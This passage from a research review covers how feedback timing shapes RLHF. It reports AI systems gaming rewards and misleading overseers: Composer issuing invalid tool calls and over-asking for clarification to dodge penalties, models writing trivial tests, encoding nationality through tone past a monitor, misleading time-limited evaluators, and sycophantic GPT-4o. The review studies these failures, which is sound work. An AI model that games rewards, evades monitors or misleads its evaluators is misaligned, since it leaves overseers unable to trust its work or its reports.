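If the old policy gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 30%, $\rho$ is 3, and the token should count three times as much, because the current policy would write it three times as often. But a few very large weights can dominate the rest. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each answer, is a standard measure of this. If one answer in a batch of 100 has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective size is about 3.9, so the batch carries about as much information as four equally weighted answers.

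Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates. Their method lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls, so the model takes smaller steps. With this and a second change that reduces noise, training remained stable even 128 updates off-policy.

Weighting tokens doesn't correct outdated estimates of how good each token was. Suppose a model starts solving an equation by factoring it, and the older version usually made mistakes after that point. Factoring will look like a bad choice in the old records, even if the current version would carry it through correctly. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrects both the estimate for each token and the weight it receives. In tests with answers 8 to 16 updates old, strengthening one correction could improve the results or make them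 worse, depending on the strength of the other.

With both corrections, the model beat the best competing asynchronous method by 2.0 points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 points on search tasks, where most of the competing methods collapsed late in training. Its advantage persisted at a lag of 64 updates, and each step ran about 1.7 times as fast as in PPO without overlap. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) instead uses an objective designed for off-policy data, and also reports high accuracy as the lag grows. The harm from a given lag therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and we can't infer from results with uncorrected GRPO how much lag would harm a better method.

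### From scores to priorities

Nearly all the measurements here are win rates, game scores or correct answers to problems, which are weak evidence about values. Tang and colleagues came closest to measuring values in one respect, since one of their four datasets concerned harmlessness. Online training also reached a higher peak than offline training on that dataset, though by a smaller margin than on summaries or helpfulness. But a preference model judged the responses, and the test questions came from the training set, so the policy may only have learned which phrases that model rated highly.

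The Pong agent that never tried to win looks more like a case of changed priorities. It learned to play part of the game well and kept doing that indefinitely, because its reward model had learned from too narrow a set of clips. These experiments don't show whether a chatbot trained on early judgements would develop an equally lopsided idea of, say, honesty.

Labels collected during training can also teach a model its labellers' habits. The summarizer that Ziegler and colleagues trained online copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. As a result, it was usually accurate. The researchers found only supported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better.

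The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, so the model may have learned what the instructions asked for. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that labellers relied on checking whether sentences appeared in the original, because this is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. The researchers didn't catch this during training, partly because the online system made the labellers' work harder to monitor.

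## Do people teach better when the learner slows down?

People need time to watch, think and respond, so they might teach a slower learner better. They might comment more often, judge more accurately, or reward different things and so give the learner different priorities. Experiments on simple tasks show that people do comment more often when a learner moves slowly. There is less evidence that their comments improve, and very little evidence about whether the learner's priorities change.

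### A virtual dog at different speeds

*A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) tested this most directly. Sixty workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, trained a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "Move the blue chair to the purple room". As the dog moved, they could reward it, punish it or do nothing. One version of the dog took a step every 0.5 seconds and another every 2 seconds. A third changed its speed based on its confidence in its next step.

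The dog's program kept a list of tasks the worker might have in mind and used the feedback to estimate how likely each one was. From these estimates it calculated the probability $p_a$ that each action $a$ was the best next step, and then the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy is zero when one action is certainly right, and it rises as the probabilities become more even. A second formula turned it into the number of seconds per step:

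$$T = 0.5 + \frac{1.5}{1 + e^{-10(H - 0.5)}}$$

A dog took a step about every 0.5 seconds when it was certain which action was right, about every 0.7 seconds when it gave one action a 90% chance of being right and another 10%, and about every 1.8 seconds when it was split evenly between two actions.

The slow dog learned a task in fewer steps than the fast dog but took more time. Each of its steps lasted four times as long, so it must have needed more than a quarter as many steps as the fast dog. The adaptive dog needed about as few steps as the slow dog, and its total time was not significantly different from the fast dog's. The share of tasks that workers taught successfully did not differ significantly between the three dogs.

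Workers rewarded or punished a larger share of the adaptive dog's steps when it was moving slowly. One explained that the slower pace "gives me time to decide whether to reward or punish". But this dog slowed down when it was unsure and most likely to make mistakes, so the workers may have been responding to its mistakes rather than its speed. A pilot study avoided this problem by using dogs that each moved at one of four fixed speeds. The slower dogs again received more rewards and punishments, although Peng and colleagues describe that analysis as preliminary.

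Of the workers who had a preference, 73% preferred a dog with a constant speed to the adaptive dog, because they found a constant speed easier to predict or control.

The dog could only choose among tasks already on its list, and it always followed the best route for the task it rated most likely. Better feedback could help it identify the right task sooner, but the dog could not develop different priorities in this experiment.

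### Which action was the reward for?

Some learners can't slow down, so their programs have to allow for human reaction time. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system that learns to predict a trainer's rewards and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. In Tetris it placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could easily comment on each one. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to get up a hill, it acted about every 0.15 seconds, so the car had already done something else by the time a trainer pressed a button.

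TAMER deals with this by dividing the credit for each reward among several recent actions. An action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

$$c = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} f(x)\,dx$$

The action began $t_2$ seconds before the reward and ended $t_1$ seconds before it. $f$ is the assumed distribution of reaction times. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses the button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

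Knox and Stone considered slowing the simulation down instead, but noted that this may change the task and may be impossible for a physical machine such as a helicopter.

A late comment can also lose its original meaning, because people judge a learner partly by what it usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to rate each step of a virtual dog from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked through forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour. The workers' average ratings of its first step were:

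| What the dog had done before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V$ is the average value of what the learner currently does there. Suppose the forbidden route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. A teacher whose dog usually takes the forbidden route then gives the detour +5, while a teacher whose dog usually takes the best route gives it −5.

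If praise for the detour arrives after the dog has learned the best route, it will push the dog back towards the detour. This is worse than being out of date in the sense described earlier, where old judgements simply covered answers that the model no longer wrote. The comparisons used in RLHF should suffer less from this problem. When a rater compares two answers to the same question, $V$ is the same for both and cancels out:

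$$A(s,a_1) - A(s,a_2) = Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)$$

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that treats feedback as an advantage and applies it to an earlier action. On a robot that acted every 0.033 seconds, COACH applied feedback to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. One of the researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can learn poorly even from advantage feedback, and they proposed a version that they proved converges.

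The pace of button presses can affect what the same robot learns. A trainer rewarded it with many quick presses for staying still near a ball, and TAMER added them together. Later the robot correctly stayed still again and received a single press. This was less reward than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still, and the robot drove off.

### More feedback, but not always a better learner

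In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) used TAMER and Tetris to study what makes people give feedback more often. They told some students that they were teaching the program and others that they were critiquing a recording. What the students were told made little difference to how often they gave feedback or how well the program learned. For both measures, the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one.

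In a second experiment, 79 students trained programs, some of which were designed to make worse moves when feedback decreased. Across all the students, this did not significantly change how often they gave feedback. Programs that always made the move they estimated to be best learned more.

The researchers then excluded students whose programs performed poorly, along with those students' matched partners. Among the 36 who remained, misbehaviour did seem to attract more feedback, though the evidence was weak. Even in this group, the extra feedback didn't lead to better play. Knox and colleagues suggest that comments on bad moves may teach a program to tell bad moves from mediocre ones, which doesn't help it much in choosing the best. Misbehaviour may also have frustrated the students and made their feedback worse.

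Peng and colleagues got a similar result with the adaptive dog. They told some workers that the dog's speed would reflect its confidence, and these workers gave more rewards and punishments. But the dog's accuracy, learning time and number of steps hardly changed.

A delay can also come after the teacher's advice. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) had people guide an agent through a Minecraft maze while seeing only part of it. One version of the agent followed each instruction at once, and another stood still for two seconds first. In a maze without hazards, people gave the delayed agent less advice, and it performed about as well as the immediate one. When the researchers added water that ended the attempt, the delayed agent took much longer to train, yet people found it the least frustrating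 version to teach. Participants in an earlier study, who could see the whole maze, rated the delayed version worst.

### Watching, pausing and rewinding

A teacher may also benefit from seeing what the learner does between lessons. Zang, Tian and colleagues (2010), in *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration*, asked 20 people to teach a program a small version of Pac-Man by playing it themselves. Half played 30 games, and the program then practised alone for 60 games. The others played 15 games and let the program practise for 30 games. They then watched its next 45 games and could pause and rewind up to 15 times to show what Pac-Man should have done.

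The interactive teachers gave an average of only 24 demonstrations, but their programs finished with significantly higher scores. All ten could also estimate how well their program played, compared with half of the other group. The teachers whose programs started worst made the biggest changes to their own way of playing.

This is some evidence of better teaching, but the corrections also began where the program had gone wrong. DAgger benefits from such examples even when the expert's judgement doesn't improve. The two groups' programs also explored differently, because Zang and colleagues turned off random moves in the interactive group from game 45. With ten people per group, the study can't separate these effects.

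Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, built an interface to address the difference between human and machine speed. Their program learned to play Frogger while a student watched. The student could freeze the game, go back up to 50 game states and take over. Each of the 49 students had at most ten minutes, after which 30 copies of the program continued training without human help.

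These copies reached an average score of 41.0, while programs that had no help reached 26.4. Three kinds of computer teacher produced scores between 41.8 and 44.8, but they had to be available throughout training. So ten minutes of human help raised scores a lot, though we can't tell how much of the gain came from pausing, because no group of students taught without pausing.

The interface only partly made up for students' slow reactions. Once a student took over, the game started moving again. The program recorded every moment without a key press as a decision to do nothing, so if a student needed half a second to react, that delay became part of the demonstration.

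Programs that scored above average when the students teaching them stopped later scored lower than the others (39.3 against 42.2). Burn and colleagues suggest that the apparently weaker teachers had shown their programs more of the game. But the difference was small, and each group of 30 copies shared one teacher, so it may be partly due to chance.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

Raters who see only finished answers get no extra time to think when a chatbot writes slowly. When people watch an answer arrive, the delay can affect their opinion of it, but studies disagree about how. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) argues for slower responses when an algorithm helps with important decisions such as parole. *Slow response times undermine trust* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people trusted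 an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* (Neuroscience News) warns that users may think a slow answer is good even when it isn't.

For raters, the time they have to check an answer matters more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the evaluators used the full three minutes and still had to skim.

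RLHF made the models' answers more convincing but barely more correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Reward model trained on judgements made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
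| Programming | Whether a program passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Everyone who judged the same kind of task had the same time limit, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors more time would have prevented.

In the first row, raters had unlimited time, but the model trained on their reward model still became about as misleading as the one trained on Chatbot Arena, so time isn't always enough. The raters had judged arguments written by people and GPT-4, not by the model in training, so their judgements may have been careful but out of date. The reward model may also have copied those judgements imperfectly.

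The programming experiment shows most clearly how a teacher's shortcuts can affect what the learner learns. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The trained model's programs became harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (an average of 558 seconds compared with 540) but made more mistakes.

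When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became better at their tasks and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. So how thoroughly a teacher checks can change what a model learns. People with more time would probably check more thoroughly, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Whether haste changes a model's priorities

Haste could make raters' judgements noisier, or it could push them in a particular direction. The consequences for the model would be quite different.

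*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a standard theory from psychology in which a person gathers evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead. In the simplest version, $v$ is how clearly the evidence favours the better option, and $a$ is how large a lead the person requires. The chance of choosing the better option and the average time taken are then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

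With $v = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, a rater is right 88% of the time and takes about 3 units of time. If a deadline makes the rater decide at half the lead ($a = 1$), accuracy falls to 73% and the time falls to about 0.9 units.

The first formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with $2av$ in place of the difference between two scores. If haste halves $a$, it therefore halves every difference between the reward model's scores but leaves their order unchanged. A policy trained on these scores would have the same priorities but pursue them less strongly, which developers could correct by halving the penalty $\beta$. They would also have to pay for more comparisons, because hasty judgements are noisier.

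The same theory implies that a quick choice often reflects a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses this to get more information from each comparison, and measures each rater's speed separately because some people are faster than others. Neither paper tests whether raters judge differently when given more or less time.

Rushing is a more serious problem when it biases raters towards one kind of answer. Suppose 60% of raters with enough time prefer an honest answer to a flattering one, but only 30% of rushed raters do. If half the judgements are rushed, the honest answer wins only 45% of comparisons, and the reward model will score flattery higher. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions will only make this result more certain.

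Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about raters under sustained stress, as a hypothesis for others to test. It would be difficult to test on existing datasets, which usually don't record raters' time on task, breaks or workload.

Unreliable judgements can be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. However, raters can be inconsistent for reasons other than being rushed.

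The closest evidence that haste itself can change a learner's priorities comes from an experiment on movie recommendations. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms trained on snap decisions pick up prejudices that people wouldn't show if they thought for longer. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, participants in the lab experiment chose among movies recommended by strangers, whose names showed whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Participants favoured their own group, and did so more strongly when the researchers had randomly assigned them to choose in a rush. Algorithms trained on more automatic choices also appeared to be more biased.

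This supports each step by which a hurried teacher could produce a learner with different priorities. However, these people were choosing movies for themselves, not trying to teach, and a movie recommender is much simpler than a chatbot.

None of these studies gave raters of chatbot answers different time limits and then compared the models trained on their judgements. An experiment could randomly assign raters to a limit of 3 or 15 minutes with the same answers, train one model on each group's judgements, and ask evaluators with no time limit to test both models. All the raters should judge an answer before they see its consequences, since waiting for those adds information as well as time.

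The experiment would also need two versions, because a person can make 20 three-minute judgements in an hour but only 4 fifteen-minute ones. Training both models on the same number of judgements would show the effect of spending longer on each judgement. Paying for the same number of hours of judging for each model would show whether a company should prefer a few careful judgements to many quick ones.

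## Should teachers judge at once or after the results are known?

A person who asks a chatbot for advice can rate it as soon as the conversation ends, or later, after acting on the advice. An immediate rating depends on the person's expectations, which the chatbot has just helped to form. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the timing of ratings affects what a model learns. Immediate ratings taught their models to raise false hopes. The models became more truthful and gave more useful advice when the judge saw the results before giving a rating.

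### Expected and actual benefit

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing advice. Its foresight value is the benefit a person expects after the conversation. Its hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts without having read the conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

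Here $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is the benefit to the person in that state, $b$ is what the person now believes, and $w$ is what the world model predicts.

Suppose a television is worth +1 to a customer if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't, while buying nothing is worth 0. The actual chance of an 8K screen is 30%, but a chatbot's sales pitch convinces the customer that it is 90%. The foresight value of buying is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the customer rates the chatbot right after the pitch, exaggerating the chance of an 8K screen earns a better rating. Exaggerating no longer helps if the customer waits until the television is unpacked, and the chatbot then gets the best average rating when the customer buys nothing.

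### Chatbots that sell televisions

In the experiment, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta, learned to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer with one essential requirement could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, some marked "not specified", but the customer had to ask about the features.

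A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated what happened next, and chose which of two shops had given better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice. In one version the model compared the shops straight after the conversations, and in the other it did so after finding out whether the chosen product met the requirement.

The customer's true utility, measured separately, was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when a suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

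| Training method | When the judge compared the shops | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (online) | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO (online) | After the simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO (offline) | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO (offline) | After the simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When teachers judged at once, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. No purchase can score below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. When teachers judged after the results were known, satisfaction and utility rose together. Restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern.

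Immediate feedback did more damage in online training than in offline training. Online training usually raised the score more in the experiments described earlier, so it also exploits a misleading score more fully.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

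| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The training also changed how the models behaved outside the shop. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 on questions about made-up information before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgements of shopping advice and 0.50 after training on hindsight judgements. It refused 62% of requests for private information at the start, 58% after immediate judgements and 71% after hindsight. These results are better evidence about values than most so far, because nothing in the shop concerned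 private email addresses. Sycophancy, measured by how far answers shifted with the user's preferences, changed little. It was 68.5% at the start, 70.0% after immediate judgements and 66.7% after hindsight.

### Hindsight without waiting

The judge in this experiment got more information without having to wait for it. A language model can simulate a purchase by writing some extra text, which takes seconds. Half of the human shoppers finished the whole study in under five minutes, so their second rating came at most a few minutes after the first. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 came from learning about the product. A customer who waited a month without finding out whether the screen was 8K would have had no reason to change the rating.

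Liang and colleagues also calculated how far ahead a judge has to look. Suppose later benefits count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and the best and worst possible benefits in one step differ by $R$. If the judge sees only the first $N$ steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, the limit is 9 when the judge sees no further steps, about 1.1 after 20 steps, and about 0.05 after 50. If a step is a day, the judge must wait seven weeks to see 50 real steps, but a simulator could run them in a single session.

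The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model, the PPO-trained chatbot still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot can't get a better rating by making rosier claims, because the simulator doesn't take those claims as input.

The judge still has to see the right results. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the first. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable, so the simulated result gave no reason to complain. To penalize the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper dishwasher, the judge would also have needed to know about the products the customer didn't buy.

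The question the teacher answers also matters. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do household tasks in a text game, such as putting a heated mug on a table. With only a reward for finishing the task, it succeeded 72.8% of the time. They then added scores for each action from a second model, which had seen the whole attempt. Success rose to 82.9% when they asked the second model whether the action had helped, but fell to 69.3% when they asked whether the task would succeed after the action. A judge that has seen how the attempt ended gives nearly the same answer to the latter question at every step, so those scores barely distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

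The model that acted as judge completed only 42.9% of the tasks itself. It often failed because it put the mug on the table before heating it. But it could more easily recognize the value of going to the microwave once it had seen what followed. The average score it gave such first steps rose from 0.41 when it saw only the attempt so far to 0.59 when it saw the rest. Hindsight can therefore let a teacher train a pupil to do things the teacher does badly.

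### When results should stay out of the reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends nearly the opposite for future systems that can plan better than their supervisors. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer predicts how useful each step will be, and the system trains on that prediction. The step's later results don't affect its reward.

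Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. For step $i$, the two methods maximize

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $a_i$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the step will help later.

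In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid and correct tests and another for a program that passed them. Suppose thorough tests score 1.0 but the program passes only 60% of them, while trivial tests score 0.9 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is higher (1.9 against 1.6), whereas MONA favours the thorough tests because it counts only the first reward when training the first step (1.0 against 0.9).

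The real models behaved this way. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, although each step was rewarded in the same way for both models.

In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant, it noted "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers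 changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances as an "extremely low margin". The monitor hardly ever caught this. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then made approval depend on results. To calculate approval for the rewritten application, they had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scored its decision. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again, because hints helped the frozen copy decide "correctly". The researchers expect approval to become less safe in general as it depends more on results. If the overseer sees all the results before judging, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the basic result in a simpler game, in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice, and began to test approval models that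 depend on results to different degrees.

MONA lets the overseer take a long time to judge a step, as long as they do so without learning what happened as a result. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission a research project or open a prediction market before approving a step, even if this takes far too long for live use.

### Which one to trust

The two methods guard against different kinds of deception. When an overseer judges actions by their expected results, the system can try to persuade the overseer that its actions are better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to do this, and they say MONA can't fix sycophancy, since flattery is rewarded within a single answer. Judging by actual results prevents this kind of persuasion, but the overseer can still be deceived by a system that can manipulate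 the results or the record of them.

Hindsight was reliable in the shop because the simulator took its facts from the product list, which the chatbot could not alter. Suppose an AI gives financial advice and also writes the client's monthly statements. If the client rates the advice after six months, the AI can earn a good rating by making the results look better in the statements than they were. An adviser who had to approve each of the AI's recommendations beforehand would be harder to fool in this way, though the AI could still persuade them to approve a bad investment.

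Hindsight therefore suits advice whose results someone can check independently, while foresight suits long tasks that give the system many chances to interfere with the check. In principle, a company could use hindsight to teach a model to answer a question and foresight to teach it to carry out a month-long project.

MONA also has a drawback, which is that an overseer can't approve a brilliant step that looks like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a blunder. The researchers thought the drawback outweighed MONA's benefits for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could usually detect and correct.

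### A new model every five hours

Liang and colleagues simulated their customers, but some companies train on real ones. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer ignores or rejects, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

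$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both percentages are relative, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from dropping unwanted ones.

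In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. Because the cycle is short, the data stay on-policy or nearly so.

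Cursor randomly assigned users to different versions of the model. After training on users' reactions, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%. The training helped, but we can't tell how much the five-hour cycle contributed because Cursor didn't report a version trained on the same reactions once a month.

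The model also found ways to game the reward. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task and thus avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second trick was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model began to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, which carried no risk. Programmers often want such questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking more and more of them and editing less and less. Cursor noticed the decline in edits and changed the reward.

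Both faults came from rules about what counted as failure. If Cursor had retrained once a month under the same rules, the same tricks would have worked. Jackson and colleagues think live training increases the risk of such tricks, because the model can exploit flaws in every part of a working product, from how the company collects data to how it calculates rewards. But that risk comes from training on a complicated system, however long the cycle is.

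### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model extremely sycophantic, is the best-known failure of training on users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked useful on their own, including an extra reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

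OpenAI had only weak warning signs before it released the model. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease, and it chose to release the model.

The rollout ran from Thursday to Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

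Months passed between versions in this training loop, since OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in about a year. But users judged the answers quickly, often with a click straight after reading them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Speed or the wrong signal?

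*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such flattery arises. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it. The reward model learns this preference, and training then amplifies it.

A simplified case shows the amplification. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer $g$ points above every correction. If training reaches the best policy for the usual RLHF objective, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

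$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,g/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting. The table shows what happens when $p$ is 20%.

| Reward model's preference | Strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) | Weak penalty ($\beta = 1/3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores 1 point more | 40% | 83% |
| Correction scores 1 point more | 8% | 1% |

The sign of $g$ determines whether sycophancy grows or shrinks, and $\beta$ determines by how much. Neither depends on how long training took or how soon the raters answered. Developers could counter sycophancy by subtracting one point from every answer that agrees with a false belief, which would return the probability in the first row to 20%. But they would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

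Shapira and colleagues checked how common the problem is by giving public reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. When they had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy on these questions increased with the number of answers. On the other questions it decreased, as the theory predicts.

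A test on live users also suggests that the strength of optimization matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained chatbots to earn "love" reactions, giving this reward a moderate weight in one version and a heavy weight in another. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and 28% with the heavy weight, but the heavily weighted chatbot also started ending conversations unnecessarily. Both versions learned from the same kind of reaction, so the difference in weight probably explains why they behaved differently.

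Live training may still encourage sycophancy for a reason other than speed. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to reward agreement when they wrote the question themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. A hired rater has less at stake in a stranger's question. Users rate answers to their own questions, so if this conjecture is right, live feedback will be more biased even when a company collects it slowly. Researchers could test this without retraining a model by having the same answers rated by the people who asked the questions and by others.

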